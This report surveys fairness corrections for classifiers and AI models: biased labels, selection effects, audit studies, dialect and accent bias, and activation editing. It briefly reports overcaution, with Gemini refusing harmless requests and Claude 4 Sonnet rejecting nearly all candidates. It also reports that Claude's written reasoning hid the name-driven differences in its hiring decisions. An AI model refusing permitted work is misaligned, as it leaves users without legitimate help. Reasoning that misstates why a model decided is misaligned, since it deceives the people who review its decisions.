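The number of groups also limits correction in practice. A lender that wants separate cutoffs for each combination of sex, race and age band soon has groups as small as those that distorted the COMPAS results, and cutoffs fitted to a few dozen people will mostly reflect noise.

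### Where the law forbids different cutoffs

In American hiring, the method is largely illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which the US Employment Service during the 1980s ranked job seekers on an aptitude test against others of their own racial group and reported these rankings to employers. Choosing the top 20% of each group is the same as setting a separate cutoff for each to achieve demographic parity.

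The ban applies even to corrections that would improve hiring. An employer with excellent evidence that a test underrates women, and that a lower cutoff for them would select better workers, still couldn't use that cutoff, though it could replace the test. Vendors such as pymetrics therefore have a strong reason to pursue fairness during training, when they can choose a model that applies one rule to all applicants and produces smaller gaps between groups.

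Other American laws have similar effects, though less directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other characteristics, so a bank would find it very hard to defend the race-specific cutoffs in Hardt and colleagues' credit example. Universities have had little room to consider race in admissions since 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

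Britain and the European Union allow some *positive action* to help disadvantaged groups, but usually not a standing rule that favours one group. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group over an equally qualified rival, provided it has no policy of automatically favouring that group. A permanently lower cutoff for one group closely resembles such a policy. Disability is an exception, since the act lets employers treat disabled people more favourably. In 2000 the European Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that sometimes required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

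An employer could argue that a corrected cutoff isn't a preference, because it only makes equally able people equally likely to pass. The American ban on adjusting test scores has no exception for this argument. The argument might carry more weight in Europe, but the employer would need convincing evidence that the model's errors differ between the groups. That evidence can't be more reliable than the labels it comes from.

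## Correcting outputs when the labels or the sample are wrong

If an organisation's records are wrong more often about one group, correcting a fair model's outputs can make them unfair. Suppose a model screens job applicants from two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, of whom 500 are qualified. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, so it satisfies equalized odds. But the assessor who wrote the labels undervalued group B and marked 200 of its qualified applicants, chosen roughly at random, as unqualified.

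| People in group B | Number | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, with the right label | 300 | 240 |
| Qualified, with the wrong label | 200 | 160 |
| Unqualified | 500 | 50 |

The employer sees only the labels, which mark 700 people in group B as unqualified. The model accepted 210 of them, a false positive rate of 30%, compared with 10% in group A. The model appears to accept too many people from group B, although 160 of those 210 are qualified.

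An equalized odds correction would respond to this false alarm. Suppose the employer has only the model's yes-or-no answers and counts both kinds of mistake equally. The correction with the fewest mistakes, judged by the recorded labels, leaves group B's answers unchanged and accepts 100 more unqualified people from group A. An unqualified applicant in group A is then three times as likely to be accepted as one in group B. If wrongly accepting someone counts twice as much as wrongly refusing someone, the correction with the lowest weighted total of recorded mistakes refuses everyone in both groups.

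Equal opportunity still gives the right answer here. It compares acceptance rates only among recorded positives, and the model accepts 240 of group B's 300, or 80%, the same as in group A. The 200 people with wrong labels were a random sample of the qualified people, so the 300 who remain are representative of them.

Real assessors' errors may be less random. An assessor might recognise the outstanding applicants in group B but mark down the borderline ones, whom the model also scores low. Suppose the model accepts 290 of the 300 qualified people with the right label and 110 of the 200 with the wrong one. It still accepts 400 of the 500 qualified people, but its recorded true positive rate in group B is now 97%, so group B appears to be favoured. The equal opportunity correction with the lowest expected loss then randomly rejects 17% of the people the model had accepted from group B. The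 two groups' recorded rates now match at 80%, but the true rate in group B has dropped to 66%.

The mistake can also go the other way. If the model accepts all 200 people with wrong labels and 200 of the other 300, the recorded rate in group B is 67%, and the correction favours group B for no reason. To predict what a correction will do, the employer therefore has to know whose labels are wrong as well as how many.

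### When a fairness constraint undoes the bias

When the errors are random, a fairness requirement can do more than leave a good model alone. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that it can lead a training program to the best possible rule even though the labels are badly biased. They assume the following:

- The best rule for each group accepts the same share of both groups.
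- That rule is wrong about the same share of people in each group, η, and these errors fall evenly on everyone. Together with the previous assumption, this makes the base rates equal.
- The data about group A are correct. In group B, which makes up a share r of the population, each qualified person stays in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified person with probability β₋. Each remaining positive label then becomes negative with probability ν.

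The program looks for the rule with the fewest recorded errors among those with equal recorded true positive rates. It finds the best rule if two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0
(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The best rule has fewer recorded errors than refusing everyone under the first condition, and fewer than accepting everyone under the second. The proof shows that no other competing rule can have fewer recorded errors than the best rule, because the number of recorded errors changes linearly between these extremes.

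For example, take 750 people from group A and 250 from group B. The best rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. Nobody is missing, but 60% of group B's positive labels have become negative. These are the recorded errors:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 150 | 95 | 245 |
| Best rule in group A, refuse all of group B | 150 | 50 | 200 |
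| Refuse everyone | 375 | 50 | 425 |

Ordinary training picks the rule in the middle row and refuses all of group B. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the true positive rates would be 80% for group A and zero for group B. Under this constraint, the program could refuse all of group B only by refusing all of group A too, and group A's labels are good enough that doing so would cause many errors. Training therefore picks the best rule. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, this holds for any amount of bias, as long as some of group B's positive labels survive.

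In this example, equalized odds would exclude the best rule, which is the one the employer wants. That rule accepts 125 people from group B, and the wrong labels make 85 of them look like mistakes. As a result, the rule's recorded false positive rate is 43% in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

Demographic parity fails when qualified people from one group are missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified but half of group B's qualified people are missing, a perfect rule accepts 50% of group A's records and 33% of group B's, which violates demographic parity. Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate when the only fault is wrong labels. That seems too pessimistic, because wrong labels don't change whom a rule accepts, so the best rule would still satisfy demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From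 Biased Data?*, derived conditions under which demographic parity leads to the best rule.

A simpler repair gives group B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share as in group A. Blum and Stangl showed that this works when qualified people are missing or have wrong labels, but it can fail when the data have both missing people and wrong labels. Suppose group B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified people. The data leave out 200 of the unqualified, and 50 of the qualified have the wrong label. That leaves 200 records with 50 positives, or 25%, which is already the correct share, so the repair doesn't change the weights or compensate for the 50 wrong labels.

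#### What this means for finished models

Blum and Stangl's constraint applies during training, when the program can still learn a different rule. In the example with 1,000 people, ordinary training produces a rule that refuses everyone in group B. As in Woodworth and colleagues' example, no later correction can repair these yes-or-no answers, but a correction that uses scores may work.

With the same 1,000 people, an accurate model of the recorded labels gives members of group B a score of 32% if the best rule would accept them and 8% if it wouldn't. In group A the scores are 80% and 20%. A cutoff of 50% for group A and 20% for group B reproduces the best rule exactly, and the recorded true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande showed why this works. If s is the true probability that a member of group B is qualified, then

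score learned from biased data = (1 − ν)s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β₋/β₊

The bias changes the scores but keeps people in the same order within the group, so a different cutoff can compensate for it. If the scores are accurate enough, the cutoff method from the previous section can therefore achieve the same result as a constraint in training.

Sharma and Deshpande also proved that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the theorem to cases where some people are harder to judge than others. They proved another version that holds for any data distribution but excludes people whose chances are close to even.

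Repeated bias can make the best rule impossible to recover. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the best rule misclassifies 20% of people, and each year 10% of group B's remaining positive labels are wrongly changed to negative. The conditions for recovery hold for 13 years. In the fourteenth, 77% of group B's originally positive labels are wrong, and the constrained program starts refusing everyone in both groups.

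All of this assumes that the groups are alike before any errors enter the labels or the sample. If the best rule in the example accepted only 25% of group B, its true positive rate there would be 57% instead of 80%, and equal opportunity would exclude that rule even if every label were correct. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption for some cases, such as crimes that two groups commit about equally often but for which the police arrest one group more. The assumption that the errors are random is harder to defend, since an assessor who marks down only borderline applicants violates it.

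### When the lender has seen only the people it approved

The theorem allows for people missing from the data, but only if they are missing at random within both the qualified and the unqualified groups. That isn't true of a lender's records, which cover only the people it chose to approve. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when a lender fits group cutoffs to such records and then applies them to all applicants.

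Suppose the lender sets the cutoffs so that 80% of past borrowers who repaid would pass in each group. In group A it used to approve almost everyone who would repay, so its records are nearly typical, and 76% of all the group's repayers pass. In group B it approved only the strongest applicants. Many others would have repaid but have lower scores, and only 50% of all repayers in group B pass. The gap that remains is

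remaining gap = (76 − 80) − (50 − 80) = 26 percentage points

Each bracket is a group's true positive rate among all applicants minus its true positive rate among approved applicants. The lender's own data show no gap.

Kallus and Zhou say that such a lender gave the two groups a different "benefit of the doubt". They proved that if the lender screened one group more harshly, so that the people it approved were unusually good risks, the corrected model disadvantages that group again. They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants whose chance of repaying depended on their number of bank accounts and late payments. For every cutoff in the advantaged group, the matching cutoff in the other group was higher when they fitted it to approved applicants than when they fitted it to all applicants.

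The proposed remedy is to give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, as in reject inference, and then re-estimate the true positive rates. This lowered the cutoffs in the simulation, but the method still requires some approved applicants of every kind and files that contain whatever the old decisions depended on.

### Testing repairs on data with known faults

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, introduced faults into data, as Ceccon and colleagues had done, but used them to test repairs. They took student records in which men and women did about equally well, treated these as correct, and damaged copies of them. They then tested eight repairs against both the damaged and the original versions.

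The records covered 7,040 students on a science and technology course and 7,632 on a social science course, both at the Open University, and 532 school pupils studying Portuguese. The task was to predict who would pass. Men passed very slightly less often on the university courses, so the researchers treated them as the disadvantaged group. (They had balanced the school data so that boys and girls passed equally often.) They introduced these faults:

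- *Label bias*: they subtracted a penalty from every man's grade, added some random noise, and worked out again who had passed.
- *Self-selection*: they removed some of the men, mostly those with low grades. This happens when weaker candidates from one group don't apply.
- *Malicious selection*: they removed men who had passed and women who had failed, as someone might do to make men look worse.

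They also tried removing men at random, but this had so little effect that they left it out of the comparison of repairs. They increased each fault in steps, trained models on the damaged data, and used only damaged data for the output corrections, as a real organisation would have to. The main results are for random forests.

Three of the repairs change the training data, and the other five correct the outputs. Three of those five are versions of *reject option*, which accepts members of the disadvantaged group and refuses members of the other when the model's confidence is low. The table shows how the repairs performed on the original, undamaged labels.

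| Repair | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reweighing*: weight the training records so that both groups pass equally often | Mostly helped, but could hurt accuracy when bias was high | Helped a lot | Helped a lot |
| *Massaging*: change borderline training labels until both groups pass equally often | Narrowed the gaps, with little benefit to accuracy | Added a lot of unfairness | Overcorrected, especially on a large dataset |
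| *Unawareness*: delete sex from the data | Helped, unless most students were men | Helped | Helped |
| *Equalized odds correction*: change some yes-or-no answers at random | Often widened gaps when bias was low; gains usually cost accuracy | Mixed | Mixed |
| *Calibrated equalized odds*: replace some people's scores with their group's average | No help, or harm | Never helped | More harmful as bias grew |
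| Reject option aiming for demographic parity | Best when bias was moderate or high | Added unfairness and cut accuracy | Overcorrected |
| Reject option aiming for equal opportunity, or for a small average gap in the two error rates | Kept or narrowed the gaps; other results mixed | Added a lot of unfairness | Helped on the science course, mixed elsewhere |

No repair was best for every fault. Reject option aiming for demographic parity did best against label bias but made things worse when people were missing from the data, because it can move decisions in only one direction. Self-selection leaves mostly the better male students in the data, so men already look better than they are, and reject option and massaging can only favour men further. Reweighing worked well against both kinds of selection because it leaves every label unchanged.

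#### Why the usual test picked the wrong repairs

Most developers can test only on the damaged labels. On the science course with label bias, the reject option versions aiming for demographic parity and equal opportunity were the two best repairs when tested on the original labels, but they looked inaccurate and unfair on the damaged ones. Massaging, unawareness and the equalized odds correction looked good on the damaged labels, but all three lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. This is expected, because a test on the damaged labels counts a model as wrong when it correctly passes a man labelled "fail".

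When people were missing from the data, a small measured gap was a bad sign. Suppose half of 500 men and half of 500 women pass, and someone deletes half of the men who passed and half of the women who failed. In the remaining records, 33% of men and 67% of women passed. A perfect model therefore shows a gap of 33 percentage points, and a developer who forces it to zero will pass men who failed or fail women who passed. Legast and colleagues similarly found that the repairs that performed best on the original data left the measured gap in the damaged data about as large as it had been without any repair.

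In this experiment, several repairs made the model both fairer and more accurate when the researchers measured them on the original labels, although developers often assume that they must give up accuracy to make a model fairer. The apparent trade-off came largely from testing on the damaged labels, where a model scores as more accurate if it repeats their bias. The result doesn't show that fairness never reduces accuracy, because the experiment started with groups whose real results were almost equal.

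That starting point also gave some repairs an advantage. Demographic parity suits a world in which both groups pass equally often, and deleting sex as a feature does little harm when sex hardly affects the outcome and the other features don't reveal it well. The equalized odds correction was at a disadvantage because the researchers' software used only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate cutoffs for each group would have worked with good scores.

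Wrong labels also did more damage than missing people when the researchers applied no repair, which agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' results. With plenty of data and informative features, the models learned the right patterns even from quite distorted samples. But when the models had only 9 of the 17 features on the university courses, distorted samples made them less fair. In that case, leaving men out of the training data worked at least as well as training on the undamaged records, though leaving them out did not work for the small school dataset.

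### Helping the wrong group

Reject option needs someone to decide which group is disadvantaged, and a wrong answer can cause harm even if the labels are right. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, found an example at a public college in Ontario. The college buys software that predicts which new students will complete their programs, and advisors contact those who seem likely to fail. Staff can't change the vendor's model, so correcting its outputs is one of their few options.

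The researchers had 168,550 student records, 97,599 for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as a black box. They then tested six corrections on 42,138 students. In this study, a positive prediction means "will succeed", so a false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts. The table shows the results for three of the corrections.

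| Correction | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 43.8% | 91.6% | 56.3% |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 43.8% | 95.6% | 77.3% |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 38.4% | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| Cutoffs for equal rates | 47.0% | 16.4% | 43.6% | 8.7% |

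*Bias mitigation* estimates how each student's prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, then changes the predictions that seem most biased against the disadvantaged group. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false positive rate from 0.563 to 0.773. These rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling students whom the changes removed from the advisors' lists.

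This happened because the researchers' version of the method treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. The result was the same in all 20 runs with different random starting points. Reject option used the same rule and also widened the gap in predictions.

McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with fewer predictions of success. Reject option cut the gap between domestic and international students from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because other parts of the method also relied on the assumption that the disadvantaged group was a minority.

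A deeper problem is that both versions of the rule treat a prediction of success as a benefit, as it would be in hiring. A struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no help. A student who is doing well may prefer not to be flagged, so no single prediction is favourable to everyone in a group.

Another correction narrowed the gap between men and women in true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for almost everyone. It missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. This is an example of what the researchers call "fairness theatre", a dashboard that looks fairer while students are no better off. The cutoffs for equal rates missed few struggling students but flagged about half of all students, far more than the advisors could contact.

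The remaining two corrections changed little. None of the six reliably helped students whose gender was unknown or non-binary, but the test data included only 42 such students, too few for a firm conclusion.

These results come from one college and a stand-in model, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods. Another programmer might not have used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. The study is therefore evidence that a hidden default can reverse a correction, but weaker evidence that all such corrections fail. The labels are also imperfect, because the college counts students who transferred or ran out of money as unsuccessful and has no record of which students its earlier support programs helped. A correction that matched these labels perfectly could still send advisors to the wrong students.

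### Using audit studies as an outside check

In hiring, an experiment can measure the bias in the labels. In an *audit study*, researchers send employers made-up applications that are alike on average except for a characteristic such as age, and count the replies each group gets. Because the researchers chose the qualifications, they don't have to assume that the groups are equally qualified. Any clear difference in replies is evidence of discrimination.

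In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested a common fairness repair using data from one of the largest such studies. Its researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 American job advertisements for sales assistants, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards. Applicants aged about 50 were 18% less likely to get a callback than those aged about 30, and applicants aged about 65 were 35% less likely.

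Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a company might to automate its screening. To repair the training data, they deleted older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. This repair happens before training, but developers usually judge it as they judge an output correction, by comparing error rates on recorded labels.

They also made a repaired set of labels to test against. They used a model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, aiming for the cases that age had most likely decided, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The table shows the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means the model favours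 the young. All the models are random forests.

| Training data | Tested on | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Recorded labels | 3.8 |
| Equal callback rates | Recorded labels | −3.1 |
| Equal callback rates | Repaired labels | 4.2 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired labels | 1.7 |

The two middle rows describe the same repair. On the recorded labels, it seems to overcorrect and favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels, it still favours younger applicants. A company that trusted the recorded labels might then correct the outputs in favour of younger applicants, which would worsen the discrimination. With neural networks, the gap on the repaired labels was even larger, at 9.5 points.

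A biased sample made the results more misleading. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, and speaking Spanish was unrelated to age in the original study. The researchers removed records until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it. The neural network trained on equal callback rates then seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

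The repaired labels are estimates, and the applicants were fictitious, so nobody knows how well they would have done the job. Training on repaired labels also had an advantage in the last row of the table, because the same method had repaired the test labels. The models were weak too. They ranked a random applicant who got a callback above a random one who didn't less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The overall callback gap between age groups is the strongest evidence that the recorded labels are biased, because it doesn't depend on any of these models.

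An employer could run a smaller version by adding matched test résumés to the ones its own recruiters read. In the audit data, 19% of younger and 14% of older applicants got callbacks. If the younger applicants' rate is the fair one, about a quarter of the older applicants who deserved a callback didn't get one. The employer can also send test applications through the finished model, much as Isley and colleagues did with male and female versions of the same application. This test doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can't distort it.

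Including both strong and borderline résumés would also show which applicants are mislabelled. If recruiters reject a quarter of deserving older applicants at every level of qualification, the errors are close to random, and an equal opportunity correction may be safe. If they treat strong applicants of all ages equally but reject many more borderline applicants when they are older, the same correction could lower the chances of the people it was meant to help.

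## Correcting the outputs of language and image models

A lender can correct a score by moving a cutoff, but a chatbot's career advice or a generated picture of a surgeon has no cutoff to move. Developers of language and image models mostly use four other corrections:

| Correction | What it acts on | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The text that the model receives, to which the developer adds something like "ignore race and sex" | No |
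| Filter | The finished answer, which a second program blocks or replaces | No |
| Internal edit | The numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer | Usually not, since a program repeats the edit each time the model runs |
| Preference training | The model's parameters | Yes |

Instructions, filters and most internal edits do not change the model's parameters, so the fault returns when someone runs the model without them. Preference training retrains the model, so it is not strictly output correction, but developers use it for the same purpose after the main training on text or images.

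Nobody can label every possible answer as right or wrong, so researchers mostly test these corrections with matched pairs. They give the model two requests that differ only in a name, a dialect or an accent, then compare the answers.

### What a filter can catch

Many filters are classifiers, so they reproduce the faults in the labels they were trained on. For example, a company that filtered its chatbot's answers with the tweet classifier from Sap and colleagues' 2019 study would probably block far more harmless answers in African American English than in white-aligned English.

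A second limit, which better labels would not remove, is that a filter checks one answer at a time. It can block a slur, but it cannot detect unfairness that appears only across many answers. For example, a model might reject 60% of one group's applicants and 50% of an equally qualified group's, even though each rejection is polite and looks reasonable.

Developers may also block an output because they have failed to fix the underlying problem. Google Photos, which labels people's pictures automatically, classified Black users as apes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that after years of failed attempts to fix this, Google turned off the recognition of primates. That prevents the insulting label, but it doesn't make the product better at recognising Black people, and users can't find their pictures of gorillas by searching for the label.

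### Adding diversity to pictures

*Position* also describes a correction made through the prompt. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO", so OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to some requests. Suppose the model draws a woman for 5% of requests for a CEO, and always draws one when the request includes "female". Adding the word to half of the requests raises the share of women to 52.5%. But the model still associates CEOs with men as strongly as before, and anyone who uses it without this correction will get women only 5% of the time.

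A correction that ignores context can make a model's outputs less accurate, as happened with Google's Gemini app. In February 2024 Google gave the app a feature for generating pictures of people. Users soon found that requests for German soldiers in 1943 or for the founders of the United States could produce pictures of Black and Asian people, and Google suspended the feature within weeks.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Google has users all over the world, and it had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did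 not say whether the tuning consisted of added instructions, further training or both.

Gemini's correction resembles demographic parity, which also ignores whether groups differ in the case at hand. That's reasonable for "a doctor", because the request leaves the doctor's race and sex open. "A German soldier in 1943" leaves them less open, and a request for a white vet or a Black teacher specifies race. A developer therefore needs a rule for recognising which requests leave the choice open, and has to test it on requests of both kinds, because counting the faces in pictures of doctors alone would have made Gemini's correction look successful.

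### Stereotypes that preference training did not reach

Unlike an added instruction, preference training changes the model's parameters. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave the first large demonstration that such training can still leave a prejudice in place. They adapted a method from linguistics, the *matched guise* experiment, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character.

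The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded how likely the model thought various next words were. For each word,

association with the dialect = average of log [P(word after dialect text) / P(word after standard text)]

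If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means the model links the word more with the dialect. Race never appears in the text. Because people who speak differently often talk about different things, Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect. The results were similar.

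Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the older models, the words most strongly linked with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that white American students chose for Black people in a 1933 study. Tests with Appalachian English and with random errors showed that the models were not just reacting to dialects in general or to unusual spelling.

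The associations also affected the models' decisions. The models linked speakers of African American English less with jobs overall, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The jobs they linked most with the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with dialect texts and 62.1% with standard ones. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they imposed the death penalty rather than life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with dialect texts and 22.8% with standard ones.

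These percentages don't predict outcomes in real courts, which don't decide cases from a single tweet. The direction of the difference is more informative because it was the same for every model in the conviction test, and for every model in the sentencing test except the smaller versions of T5, an older family from Google.

To see what preference training had done, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the top five words for each model from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

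| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen when the prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Words linked with African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the hidden ones hardly changed. Larger models were better at processing the dialect and showed less open prejudice, but they showed more hidden prejudice.

The abstract states that preference training "exacerbates" the discrepancy between open and hidden stereotypes, but the discrepancy grew because the open stereotypes improved. The hidden stereotypes were slightly stronger in GPT-3.5, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

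The explanation is plausible, though. Raters can mark down an answer that insults Black people, but they can't detect a hidden association by reading the career advice the model gave to one person. They would also need to see the advice it would have given to someone who wrote the same thing in another dialect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

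The reward model, which scores answers during this training, can add its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that reward models matched people's preferences less well for texts in African American English and often scored these texts lower than equivalent texts in mainstream English. More preference training with such a reward model could therefore push a chatbot further from the dialect.

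### Hidden associations beyond dialect

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for the same pattern without using dialect. They adapted the *implicit association test* from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. Timing a language model this way isn't useful, so they had the model do the pairing. For example, they might give it two names, Julia and Ben, and a list of words such as "management", "salary", "parents" and "wedding", and have it write one of the names next to each word. The score is 0 if both names get the same mix of words, and 1 if Ben gets all the words about work and Julia gets all the words about home.

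The eight models tested had all been through training meant to make them harmless, and they mostly rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly. They still showed widespread stereotyped pairings across race, sex, religion and health. In a second test, the models had to make decisions about two people at once, such as who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. Their choices tended to follow the same stereotypes.

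Pairing names with words is an odd task that almost requires a pattern, and a model may simply complete the most familiar one. The decisions are better evidence of possible harm. They also suggest why ordinary testing misses the problem, since a model that rates two people separately can give both good marks. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger dialect bias when models make side-by-side comparisons. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank applications is asking for this kind of comparison.

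### More recent tests of dialect and accent

Comparing a model's responses to standard and African American English doesn't show whether race or the dialect's low prestige causes any difference. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate these effects by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but both suggest a Nigerian speaker. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

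The researchers had the models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "corrupt". More than half a million scored judgements showed that models can still attach different stereotypes to different dialects. This usefully updates Hofmann and colleagues' study, which tested older models, but commercial models with extra layers of correction may behave differently.

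The problem extends beyond English and beyond race. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, reports that models attached stereotypes to speakers of German dialects in nearly all tests. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), the study behind such findings, reports that telling the models openly that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing them text in it, the reverse of the pattern with African Americans. One likely reason is that developers had trained the models not to disparage races but had never considered speakers of German dialects. If so, preference training removes open stereotypes only about the groups that someone thought to include.

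Some newer models take speech directly, so an accent can affect the answer even if a transcript would look the same. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the speaker's accent changed such models' answers on five kinds of task. In a check with 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 for giving advice but only 1.97 for reviewing job candidates, so a developer who tested only the hiring task would have concluded that accent hardly mattered. The models ranked in much the same order, from most to least biased, as they had on a different collection of recordings, so the differences between them are probably not due to a few unusual voices.

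*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested whether speech models could identify speakers' accents. Of 180 answers, 171 were "mainstream US English", whatever the speaker's accent, and the models never correctly identified Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American accents. Asking a model to identify an accent therefore doesn't show whether the accent changed its other answers. A developer can find that out only by comparing those answers across accents.

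### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

Employers usually can't retrain a commercial language model, but they can easily instruct it not to discriminate. Early tests of such instructions were encouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instructions would still work in conditions closer to real hiring.

The experiment used real résumés from people in information technology, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model answered yes or no on whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Since the résumés were otherwise identical, any difference in interview rates was due to the names.

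With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the racial gap for the four open-weight models below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points. These are averages over the four instructions, and some combinations of model, instruction and context had gaps of up to 15 points.

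A gap of 11 points can be enough to fail the four-fifths rule. If 40% of one group and 51% of the other got interviews, the ratio would be 0.78.

Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference, and they did not find the cause. The direction of the gaps seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found models harsher on speakers of African American English. But Karvonen and Marks signalled race through names, which suggest it almost openly, while Hofmann and colleagues used dialect, which suggests it indirectly. Training that discourages prejudice against named groups could make models overcorrect in response to names and change nothing in their response to dialect, though neither study tested this.

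Small changes to the prompt also had effects that an employer could not have predicted. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, even with the reasoning. (For that test the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because it rejected nearly everyone.)

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a different decision on 63 résumés when only the name changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, and each gave a respectable reason, such as the candidate's experience, so a reviewer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

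### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the information about race and sex inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds roughly to a direction. The edit works as follows:

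1. Run the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that runs from one group to the other.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation, v, to that midpoint:

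new v = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose texts about white people have an average position of 3 and texts about Black people an average of −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit gives every text a position of 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but it made the two Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

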